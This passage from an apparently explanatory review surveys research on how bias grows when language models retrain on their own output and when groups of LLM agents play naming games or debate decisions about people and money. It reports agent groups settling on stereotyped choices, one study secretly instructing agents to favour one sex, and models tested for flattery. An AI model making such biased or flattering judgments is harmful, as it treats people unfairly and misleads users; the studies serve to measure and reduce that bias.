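The control run with human text rules out the extra training as the cause. The growth also followed existing stereotypes in some professions. With continuations and no restarts, the model was 9 points more accurate for female nurses than for male ones at the start, and 43 points more accurate after five rounds. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 to 49 points. Other professions moved up and down without a clear trend.

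A developer could easily miss the growing gender gap because the model's perplexity on its own training text kept improving, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the run with continuations and no restarts. The model's score on a broad knowledge test did decline, but it had hardly changed after the first round, when the gap had already risen by almost three points.

When the same model kept training on new biographies, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost to where it had started. Accuracy had dropped from 80% to 72%, and the knowledge score had fallen to about what guessing would produce, so this doesn't look like a recovery. The gap may have closed because the model had become worse for everyone.

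These results also show that faithful sampling isn't enough to keep bias from growing, because a model can learn a more stereotyped version of the data and then sample faithfully from that. The gap grew even though Proskurina and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.9, close to plain sampling, and about half of the text in the runs with continuations was human-written.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the reuse of a model's own text with the loss of users that Hashimoto and colleagues studied. If a language model serves some users badly, they send it fewer queries, and the next model has less data about them. Both problems can thus affect the same group at once.

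### How much human data is enough?

The bound implies that a steady share of human data should keep the amplification finite, but experimental results differ on how much it helps. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained language models on logical expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The models' outputs became less diverse over successive generations, and fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

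In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own versions of US political news. The model became more politically skewed with each round, mostly towards the right. Three remedies, including overfitting and accumulating data over the rounds, did not stop the bias from growing, even when they controlled the general loss of quality.

Overfitting helped in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments but failed here. These results can both hold because overfitting can only help if it lowers δ for the bias being measured, and quotation marks may respond differently from political slant. A remedy that works for one kind of bias therefore needs to be tested again for each other kind. Developers also can't conclude that a model's bias is under control because the model looks healthy.

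The bound also assumes that human data keep coming from the original distribution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the generator's outputs change people's preferences, and those preferences then determine which outputs go into the next training set.

For a rough estimate, suppose that human-written data pick up half of the latest model's bias. If people supply half of the new data, the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the limit on amplification doubles from 2δ to 4δ. If they supply 20%, the gain rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the limit from 5δ to 10δ. A developer who tracked only the share of human-written text would not notice either increase.

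## Can LLM agents that show no preference alone favour one outcome as a group?

Groups of LLM agents form a feedback loop through their prompts, without retraining. Ashery and colleagues tested whether this loop can give a group a preference that its members don't show alone.

### The naming game

The experiment is a version of the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. In the classical version, every player keeps a list of words for the same object. One player says a word from its list to another. If the listener already has that word, both players delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. Simulated populations end up with one shared word, and groups of people have done the same in laboratory versions.

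In the LLM version, 24 copies of one model play the game. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt includes its last five rounds and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt mentions only "Player 1" and "Player 2", not a group, so agents have no reason to aim for agreement beyond their current partner.

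The names appear in a new random order every time, because models often favour whatever comes first in a list. Agents also have to answer before they give reasons, so that their written reasoning can't strengthen a preference.

Ashery and colleagues ran the game with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Groups of every model came to agree on one letter when they had ten to choose from. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also came to agree on one letter, as did groups that chose from all 26.

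Agreement alone is not a bias, but some letters won far more often than the roughly one run in ten expected if all ten were equally attractive. The favoured letters differed between models. Single Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents already had a detectable preference among the ten letters, while single Llama 2 and Claude agents had none. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A before any interaction, and their groups settled on A, an example of ordinary individual bias.

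### How M beat Q

In the clearest test, Ashery and colleagues had agents choose between only two letters, Q and M. They first asked single agents with an empty memory to choose, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models. They then ran 40 games per model.

| Model | M as a single agent's first choice | Runs in which the group settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
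| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from an even split. At group level, the three Llama results are too uneven to put down to chance. The Claude result could be chance, because two equally likely letters would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The result also depends on which letters are used. Llama 3 groups picked X over Y in all 40 runs but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily happen by chance.

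To find out where M's advantage came from, Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama 3.1 agents chose in each memory state during their first three rounds. In the first round, an agent chose M with a probability of 0.508. In the second, it nearly always played what its partner had just played. After a partner played M, the agent chose M with a probability of 0.951 if it had played Q itself and 0.990 if it had played M. After a partner played Q, the probability of choosing M was below 0.01 in both cases. The probability of M averaged 0.487 over the four states, a slight lean towards Q, compared with the slight lean towards M in the first round. Neither lean was statistically significant.

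At this point the agents do little more than copy. A small surplus of M in one round leads to a surplus of about the same size in the next, so the gain is about 1, as in the policing urn with equal crime rates.

The third round is different. Eight two-round histories are likely by then, and they form four pairs in which one history is the other with the letters swapped. Each history below lists the agent's own letter and then its partner's, for both rounds.

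| History | Probability of M | Same history with letters swapped | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM, then MQ | 0.549 | MQ, then QM | 0.848 |
| QM, then MM | 1.000 | MQ, then QQ | 0.004 |
| QQ, then QM | 0.936 | MM, then MQ | 0.159 |
| MM, then MM | 0.999 | QQ, then QQ | 0.011 |

If the agent treated the letters alike, the two probabilities in each row would add up to 1. They add up to 1.397, 1.004, 1.095 and 1.010, so the average probability over all eight histories is 0.563 instead of 0.5. Nearly four fifths of this excess comes from the first row, which describes agents that failed to match twice and switched letters in between. These agents have no clear guidance from their history, and they tend to pick M.

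A lean of six points can decide all 40 runs because it acts in every round. The same table allows a rough estimate of its effect. This estimate isn't in the paper, and it ignores everything before the last two rounds. Suppose nearly everyone plays Q and a few agents stray to M. A stray M can appear in an agent's history as its own first choice, its first partner's choice or its second partner's choice. (The agent's own second choice nearly always copies its first partner's.) In these three cases, the agent then plays M with probabilities 0.004, 0.549 and 0.936, which add up to about 1.5. A small share of M choices therefore grows by about half in each round. For a stray Q in a group that plays M, the sum is 0.99, so Q doesn't spread. The group therefore favours M even though a single agent's first choice is close to even.

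The experiment supports this. When Ashery and colleagues started a Llama 3.1 group with only Q in every agent's memory, the group switched from Q to M without outside intervention.

The bias also appeared when random six-character strings replaced the letters, and when the prompt was rewritten as a story or a list of bullet points. A base version of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to follow instructions, had it too. When this model chose between two random strings, its probability of choosing the eventual favourite was 0.506 in the first round, 0.630 in the second and 0.592 in the third. In all these cases the agents' choice rule treated the options unequally from the start, but a test of the first choice could not reveal this, so it is debatable whether the individual bias was absent or hidden.

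Ashery and colleagues then tested how hard it was to overturn each letter once a group had settled on it. They added committed agents, which always play the other letter. In a Llama 3 group of 48, one committed agent overturned Q, but overturning M took six. In groups of 24, Llama 2 took 11 for Q and 16 for M, and Llama 3.1 took none for Q and 10 for M. Claude took five for either letter, which is another reason to doubt that it had much of a preference for M. In the Llama groups, M was both easier to reach and harder to leave. In dynamical systems terms, it had the larger basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in a given state.

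### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The simulation code contains the classical pruning rule, by which agents that match keep only the word they matched on. They argue that this rule makes later matches on that word more likely by construction, so the agreement is trivial.

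Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models may have read about such games. They gave 14 models the description of the game and asked ten times whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing published results, and disguising the names wouldn't hide the structure of the game. Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by a game that no model could have seen before.

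In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended the experiment. They asked models if their game was against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent that believed this would stick to the first name that worked. If all agents did so, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. They also cited the committed agents and Llama 3.1's unprompted switch from Q to M, since a model following a script for coordination games should keep a convention that works.

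The pruning objection affects only the claim about agreement. Pruning treats all names alike, so it can help a group agree on a name but can't make the group favour M. Pruning also doesn't seem necessary for agreement. In a later simulation by the same team, described below, an agent's memory just adds the newest round and drops the oldest, and groups still agree.

The leakage objection is stronger against the word "spontaneous" than against the finding of collective bias. Repeating what worked and copying the partner after a failure could well come from texts about games. The success of the committed agents doesn't rule this out, because an agent that had learned only "match your partner" would also give in to partners who never change. But no text about naming games includes a rule that M should beat Q, let alone one for which of two random strings should win. Training data may be why Llama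 3.1 leans towards M when it is in doubt, but the collective bias would still exist. Barrie and Törnberg mention bias only once, when they describe the precautions against preferences in single agents.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, examined this dispute using twelve small open-weight models, which anyone can download. In groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names, ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Whether a model recognised a game when asked did not predict how it behaved in any of the study's five games, which counts against the leakage objection. However, conventions also formed when the payoffs rewarded mismatching, which is easier to explain if the agents match out of habit than if they respond to their incentives.

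The same experiment shows that a shared preference can easily be mistaken for negotiation. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five for which Bin Tareaf had kept the full record, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent got the list in its own random order, these models took 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name as before, because their agents favoured it from the start.

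De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar result with a different design. Agents on a square grid saw whether their four neighbours had said "yes" or "no", then chose one of the two themselves. In all three small models tested, a built-in preference for one word explained far more of the agreement than the neighbours' influence did. Agreement within a group is therefore evidence of collective bias only if someone has checked what its members prefer on their own.

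### Amplified, created and reversed

In the later simulation, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words from a benchmark for social stereotypes, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young". They used Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. *PNAS* published their paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, in August 2026.

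Asking a language model for every choice in thousands of large groups would take too much computation, so Flint and colleagues extracted each model's choice rule in advance. They prompted the model with each of the 1,365 memory states possible with two words, including memories that are not yet full, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two words. Simulated agents then chose a word at random using the probabilities for their current memory.

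They checked the shortcut on Phi-4 with a memory of three rounds, comparing the extracted probabilities with 1,000 written answers for each of 64 memory states. The two differed significantly at the 5% level in four states, and about three would do so by chance. In the three cases they compared, groups that ran on the extracted rules also behaved much like groups that used real model calls.

In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways, and both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 provide an example of each:

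- With "American" and "Mexican", single agents already leaned towards "Mexican", and groups settled on it more often than that lean would suggest.
- With "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but groups favoured "African".
- With "straight" and "gay", single agents leaned towards "straight", but groups favoured "gay".

The direction also depends on the model. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, yet QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his". A developer who tested only the first choice could not predict which word each group would settle on.

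Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", which sounds more alarming than what they measured. According to *More different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, an article from the lead author's university, City St George's, the term means a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values. A group that agrees on the word "gay" in a matching game, for example, hasn't expressed an opinion about anyone.

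### Why larger groups leave less to chance

The most important result is that larger groups favoured one word more strongly. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 62.6% in the smallest groups to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% in the three larger sizes. The other pairs and models followed the same pattern. Above some threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word.

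The threshold ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White", where chance still played a part in smaller groups. Group size can also determine whether a bias is reversed. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reverse that preference.

Small groups show something close to random lock-in and large groups show a directional bias, although their agents follow identical rules. Chance has less effect as a group grows. If 24 neutral agents each make a first choice, the share that picks a given word has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is half a percentage point.

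To find out where a group goes when luck plays no part, Flint and colleagues wrote down a mean-field equation, which describes an infinitely large group in which anyone can meet anyone:

d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σ *xᵢxⱼPₖ*(*i*, *j*), summed over all pairs of memory states *i* and *j*.

Here *xₖ* is the share of agents in memory state *k*, and *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term counts agents that leave state *k*, and the second counts those that arrive. The choice rule determines every *Pₖ*, so the equation has no free parameters.

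Full agreement, where every agent's memory is full of the same word, can be a resting point of this equation. Flint and colleagues calculated whether a small disturbance there would grow (a gain above 1) or die out (a gain below 1). For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word is stable in all eleven pairs. But a Llama 3.1 group that had agreed on "White" would drift away from it, while agreement on "African" would last, much as Llama 3.1 groups had abandoned Q for M.

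When both outcomes are stable, the one a group reaches depends on which basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead to a given outcome) it starts in. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group settles on A if at least 45% of the first choices are A, and on B otherwise. Neutral agents choose A half the time on average, so the group usually settles on A. It settles on B only if the share of A falls below 45% by chance, which happens in about 27% of runs with 24 agents, about 2% with 400, and fewer than one in a million with 2,400.

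Reversal works in the same way. If single agents choose A 55% of the time, but A needs 60% of the first choices to win, a large group will always end up with B. (Real groups also have luck in later rounds, and the border runs through 1,365 memory states, so a single percentage simplifies it a great deal.)

A word that wins every time is therefore not necessarily the only one a group could settle on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the other word can also be a stable convention, even though large groups that start from the same conditions never reach it. For example, a GPT-4o group whose agents began with memories full of "White" would keep using that word.

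Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, worked out a formula for the transition from luck to bias in a simpler naming game. There are no points, and only the listener learns from an exchange. If agents could pass on their exact probabilities, a perfectly balanced group would stay balanced forever. But a speaker has to pick a word, so a 50–50 speaker sends a message that is entirely A or entirely B, and the listener treats this accident as evidence. The probability that A eventually wins is approximately

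1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), with Γ = *mNh*/*α*.

*N* is the number of agents and *m* the number of words per message. The learning rate *α* is how far a listener moves towards what it hears, from 0 for not at all to 1 for complete copying. The bias *h* is a small, constant tilt towards A in what speakers say, measured on the scale of log-odds. Take *h* = 0.01, which turns a 50% chance of saying A into 50.25%, with one word per message and a learning rate of 0.2:

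| Agents | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|
| 8 | 60% |
| 24 | 77% |
| 100 | 99.3% |
| 800 | practically 100% |

Even 10,000 trials with a single agent would usually miss a tilt this small. The formula also implies that chance has more influence on the outcome when agents learn faster from one another, because each accidental word has a larger effect. Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o fit the general pattern. When agents had to choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied among groups of 8, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

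Larger groups don't always agree more, though. For two of the eleven word pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", large Llama 3.1 groups often never settled, because neither word was a fully stable convention. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a different set-up, where agents can see what the whole group is doing. Agreement there broke down above about 30 agents for Llama 3 and 80 for GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

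Which word wins can also depend on who meets whom, not only on the model and the words. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents with the same extracted choice rules on networks, where each agent meets only its neighbours. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" in every run when 10,000 agents could all meet one another, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. This reversal became stronger in larger groups, so it isn't due to chance.

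### Newer models

All the models in Ashery and colleagues' study date from 2023 or 2024, and the newest in Flint and colleagues' is QwQ-32B from early 2025. As of late 2026, these models are several generations old. The network study came out in October 2026 but reused the old choice rules, so it provides no evidence about newer models.

Some of the mechanism does carry over. Tanaka found that larger groups were slower to move away from an even split early on, in the predicted way, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as GPT-4o. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in groups of 20 to 500 that chose between opinions instead of names. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased, while the agents' own lean towards one opinion tended to shrink. The paper concludes that larger groups are at least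 as likely as smaller ones to end up with an opinion their members don't favour.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent naming games in *Who Is the Influencer?*, using models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their agents chose between meaningless five-letter labels, with a memory of 20 names and no points to win. In a group of only Claude Haiku 4.5 agents starting with empty memories, the agents came to agree on a label, but the winning label varied between runs, which the paper attributes to chance.

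A directional bias appeared when Minegishi and colleagues mixed models. Each group contained equal numbers of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and each model's agents started with a memory full of their own label. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two models per group, the stronger model's label won 67% of runs in the GPT-5 family and 81% in the Claude 5 family. They attribute this to larger models repeating the most common label in their memory more consistently, so that what they hear from others changes their choices less. The labels had no influence on the result, so testing which label an agent prefers could not have predicted it.

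That experiment answers a different question from the one about Q and M. No study seems to have confirmed that single agents running the strongest models of 2026 are neutral between two options, and then tested enough groups of the same model to find out whether they choose one option more often.

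## Does discussion between LLM agents bias decisions about people and money?

Nobody is worse off if a group of agents settles on M instead of Q, but researchers also have groups of agents discuss investments, court cases and medical questions. In the usual format, called a debate, each agent first answers alone, then sees the others' answers and revises its own, usually over several rounds. Debates can make answers more accurate, but the revisions also form a feedback loop.

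Okawa ran seven-round debates on two practical tasks. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano proposed ways to invest $10,000 in five assets. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money that went into US assets or, in a separate analysis, into technology. In the second task, six copies of GPT-3.5 or of GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Here bias meant that the model preferred its own answers. The investment results are averages over 50 runs, and the judging results cover 148 pairs of answers.

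At temperatures below about 0.5, the groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds, which was less likely at higher temperatures. The low-temperature groups also earned lower investment returns and agreed less with human judges.

Five weeks of returns are too few to separate good investing from luck. It is also unclear what an unbiased portfolio would look like, because American companies make up more than half the value of the world's stock markets. GPT-3.5's preference for its own answers is better evidence of bias, since GPT-4 is generally the stronger model.

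### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Okawa explains these results with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. For a choice between options A and B, the equation is

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[β(*J* · *m*(*t*) + *h*)].

- *m*(*t*) is the group's lean in round *t*. It runs from −1, when every agent picks B, to +1, when every agent picks A. The share that picks A is (1 + *m*)/2.
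- *J* is conformity, which here means how strongly the group's current lean pulls on each agent.
- *h* is the agents' own lean towards A, which they have even without seeing any other answers.
- β is 1 divided by the sampling temperature, so a low temperature strengthens both influences.
- tanh is a function that hardly changes small numbers but levels off at −1 and +1, so the lean can't exceed those limits.

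Suppose βh is 0.01. An agent on its own then picks A 50.5% of the time, which few tests would detect. If β*J* is 0.5, the lean in each round is about 0.01 plus half of the previous round's lean, so it settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02. If β*J* is 1.5, the lean grows from 0.01 to 0.025 and then 0.047, before eventually leveling off at about 0.86.

| β*J* | Final lean | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
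| 0.5 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% |

Near an even split, β*J* is the loop's gain, which is why the outcome changes so much around 1.

The growth takes time, however. With β*J* at 1.5, only about 65% of the agents would choose A in round seven, so the much faster consensus in Okawa's debates requires stronger conformity or a larger initial lean.

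The equation also leaves out chance, which matters a lot in small groups. If 11 agents each pick A with a probability of 50.5%, A leads after the first round in only about 51% of debates. When β*J* is 1.5, a lead for B grows too, and the group's lean settles at about −0.85. A small group whose agents favor A this slightly therefore locks in on A or B almost at random. Okawa reports several results as the absolute value of *m*, which measures how one-sided a group became but not which option won.

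### Temperature, contact and conformity

To test the model, Okawa used two tasks without a correct answer. In one, the agents chose between the letters O and I. In the other, they chose whether Jane or John should take on duties such as coordinating a security detail or arranging food and drinks. Okawa could control *h* with a setting that raises or lowers a model's score for a particular word. At low temperatures, even a weak nudge made the groups nearly unanimous, while at high temperatures it had much less effect.

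Discussion is not the only cause of this, because a low temperature also sharpens each agent's own preference, whether or not it sees other answers. A biased result at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence of social influence. Growth in the bias from one round to the next is stronger evidence, and Okawa's investment and judging debates showed such growth.

The number of answers each agent sees also affects how far a group leans. In the full version of the model, *J* is the pull of one answer multiplied by that number. Suppose there are 11 agents and each visible answer adds 0.15 to β*J*. If every agent sees all ten others' answers, β*J* is 1.5, and the slight lean from the earlier example grows to 93%. If each sees only five, β*J* is 0.75 and the share stops at 52%. In Okawa's experiments, with 20 runs per setting, groups were, as predicted, less one-sided when agents saw fewer answers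 or when the software sampled from a wider range of words.

Okawa also estimated each language model's conformity from how its groups changed between rounds. DeepSeek V3 had the highest value. Llama models and the base version of Qwen also conformed, although they had almost no gender lean of their own. The GPT models had negative values, meaning their agents tended to move away from the majority.

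Negative conformity creates a balancing loop. With β*J* at −0.5, a lean of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.007, so the group is less biased than a single agent. Negative conformity is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4.1 Nano groups that became nearly unanimous at low temperatures. If the estimate is right, those groups probably became nearly unanimous more because each agent's own preference sharpened than because the agents conformed.

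The equation itself seems to hold more widely. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* fitted the same kind of tanh curve to groups of agents running on other language models.

Developers can also try to reduce conformity directly. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes removing the names from answers, so that an agent can't tell its own answer from the others'. This is meant to stop agents from deferring to other agents or favouring their own views.

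### Stereotypes and their baselines

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used questions that have a correct answer, unlike Okawa's gender task. Each question describes people from two social groups but doesn't give enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". Choosing either group counts as a stereotype. The baseline is a single agent answering alone.

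In some runs, the agents had prompts to speak for the two groups in the question, such as young people and old people, while in others they represented no group. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1 mini conversations without stereotyped final answers on one of the three question sets.

| Set-up | Agents speak for the two groups | Agents represent no group |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86.4% | 93.1% |
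| Four agents, cooperating | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, debating | 77.6% | 92.8% |
| Four agents, competing | 26.7% | 86.5% |

The comparison puts groups at a disadvantage because, by the paper's definition, a conversation passes only if all four agents end on a neutral answer. If four agents each avoided stereotypes 90% of the time, independently and without discussion, all four would do so only 66% of the time. Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual disadvantage is smaller, but it could easily explain a drop from 86.4% to 84.3%.

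The competing groups look very different when compared with their own first answers. Among GPT agents, competitive discussion slightly reduced the number of stereotyped answers over the rounds, while cooperative discussion more than doubled it. Before the agents gave their first answers, the prompt had already told them they were competing, so much of the bias in the competing groups may have come from the prompt rather than the discussion.

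New stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first exchange, and later rounds rarely removed them. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) likewise found that when language models debated as judges, bias rose above that of a single judge in the first round, with little evidence that it fell afterwards. Cutting a debate from seven rounds to three would therefore probably prevent little of the bias.

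*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) defines bias without needing a correct answer. Its test has 70 scenarios about matters such as organ transplants, visas and job offers. Each scenario has three candidates who differ in age, gender and race, and every agent divides 100% among them. Bias is how far the split is from equal thirds, measured by the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Scores are scaled so that the first agent's average is 1. When four identical agents answered in sequence, each with access to the earlier agents' reasoning, the score rose along the chain. Giving the agents different professions or roles didn't stop the rise, although an agent assigned to re-examine the earlier answers sometimes lowered the score temporarily.

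However, an unequal split can be fair. In one example, there is one kidney for three patients, aged 50, 80 and 90. The first agent gives the 50-year-old 80%, citing longer life expectancy, and the last agent gives 90%. By this measure, bias has risen by 29%, but many doctors would consider an equal split worse.

Conversely, the measure can count a confused answer as nearly free of bias. In an example about choosing a date, three agents favour a 40-year-old over two people aged 70 and 90. The fourth agent returns to an almost exactly equal split between the three, but its explanation is about an insurance claim for water damage.

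The prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which a responsible employer would tell them to ignore. In a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the final choices favoured younger people, women and Black people.

The bias can also differ from run to run. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace whose agents had numbers instead of names. The program assigned tasks at random, and every agent had an 80% chance of success at every task. Within each run, the agents still came to see particular colleagues as suited to particular jobs. These associations nearly evened out when averaged over all runs, which suggests random lock-in. When the agents had names, ages and physical descriptions, the average stayed uneven and followed social stereotypes.

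Guo and Xu then had another agent, the boss, assign tasks based on past events. Their index of role stereotyping averaged about 0.9 with the boss and 0.7 with random assignment. The boss relied on a history that its own earlier assignments had shaped, much like a police department that plans patrols from its own records. Every agent was equally good at every task, so that history could not reveal any real differences in ability.

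Sometimes opinions shift without any biased agent in the group. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 Llama 3.2 agents discuss four political topics, with opinions scored from −2 to +2. Most agents started between −1 and +1, while up to ten always stayed at +2. Ten such agents moved the others by 1.5 to 1.9 points. But even without them, the average rose by 0.66 to 0.78 points on vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change, though it hardly moved on AI regulation. The starting opinions were assigned at random, so the agents may have returned to the model's usual views. A control group that reconsidered its opinions without discussion could have tested this.

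### When discussion reduces bias

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* compared groups of three different models with the same models working alone. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether a bank customer is a credit risk. Bias was the gap between men and women on several measures of accuracy.

Discussion usually reduced the gap. The accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. The gap in how often the system correctly identified positive cases, such as high earners, fell by 80% on both tasks. But the gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that were right, rose by 6% on the income task and 10% on the credit task.

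Large increases were rarer. At the 95th percentile, the accuracy gap grew by 38% on the income task and 45% on the credit task. In the most extreme cases, the precision gap grew about tenfold. The paper reports changes as percentages of the original gap, which makes increases look larger than decreases, because a gap can shrink by at most 100% but can grow by any percentage. A gap that grows tenfold must have started below 10 percentage points.

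Some groups had accuracy gaps outside the range of their members' gaps. In one group, the three models had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 points alone and about 13.5 points together. In another, gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points fell to 7.7 with one form of discussion. These differences are small for a test on 488 people. If a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, a two-point change could come from different answers about roughly three women. The single agents also had to answer without giving reasons, while the groups wrote out their reasons, so some of the change may come from the reasoning and not the discussion.

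*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* avoided some of these problems by introducing the bias deliberately. Agents predicted whether students would pass a course, and some prompts secretly told them to favour female or male students in borderline cases. The paper compared the results with those from the same system without the secret instruction, and measured bias as the fall in predicted failures for the favoured group plus the rise for the other group.

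Adding a second agent sometimes reduced the planted bias. When an agent that favoured female students worked alone, the effect averaged 0.246 across five language models. Adding an unbiased agent that explained patterns in the data lowered the average to 0.205. The effect fell for three models but rose for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.

A conventional statistical predictor helped much more. In the last set-up, the system accepted the predictor's result whenever it agreed with the language model on pass or fail, and otherwise asked another agent to judge. With one biased predicting agent, this cut the average effect by 74% compared with the two-agent system. The protection weakened when all the agents, including the judge, had the same secret instruction, and for Gemini 3 the effect rose from 0.077 to 0.366.

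The paper concludes that the combined effect of the agents' biases is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In this last set-up, when the instruction favours female students, that is true for only two of the five language models. For the other three, the combined effect is smaller than the sum. The experiment also measures how well agents pass on an instruction, which may differ from how they develop a bias without being instructed to.

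Nguyen and colleagues also found a small exception to their general trend. On another of their question sets, cooperating GPT-4.1 mini agents that represented no group avoided stereotypes 88.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% for a single agent. The difference is tiny, but the cooperating agents had to meet a stricter rule for passing.

### Does mixing models help?

Okawa found that mixed groups reached a weaker biased consensus than groups of identical models. With three agents at a temperature of 1.2, the identical groups ended with leans between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the model and on how strongly Okawa nudged it. A group with one GPT-4.1, one Llama 405B and one DeepSeek agent stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa closely predicted the mixed group's behaviour using only estimates from the identical groups, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to the mixed group's own debates.

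Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixing models did not stop the amplification. They passed each scenario through four fully connected units of agents. The final score was 2.04 times the first agent's score for GPT-4o mini, 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times for a mixture of the two. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, cites this result as a reason not to treat mixing providers as an established remedy.

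The two findings are compatible, and averaging can explain both. In Okawa's model, a mixed group's response is the average of its members' responses, so its gain near an even split is the average of their gains. Suppose half the agents have a β*J* of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, all with the same slight lean as before. A group of only the first kind would end with 93% of agents choosing A, a group of only the second kind with 51%, and the mixed group with about 63%. The mixed group is less biased than the worse uniform group but more biased than the better one.

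In the example, the mixed group also ends well below the midpoint of 72%. The mixture in Li and colleagues' experiment likewise scored 1.44, below the midpoint of 1.62. This is only a rough match, because their score measures distance from equal thirds rather than a lean towards one option.

Bias can still run away in a group that mixes models. If the members' gains are 1.5 and 0.9, for example, the average is 1.2, which is above 1. Mixing works better when the models lean in opposite directions, because their preferences partly cancel out. But models from different companies don't always differ that much. Bosnjakovic tested 18 models for traits such as flattery and overconfidence, and on most of these traits, models from the same company differed about as much as the companies' averages did. Mixing can even create a bias toward one option, as in the naming games where the strongest model's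 label usually won.

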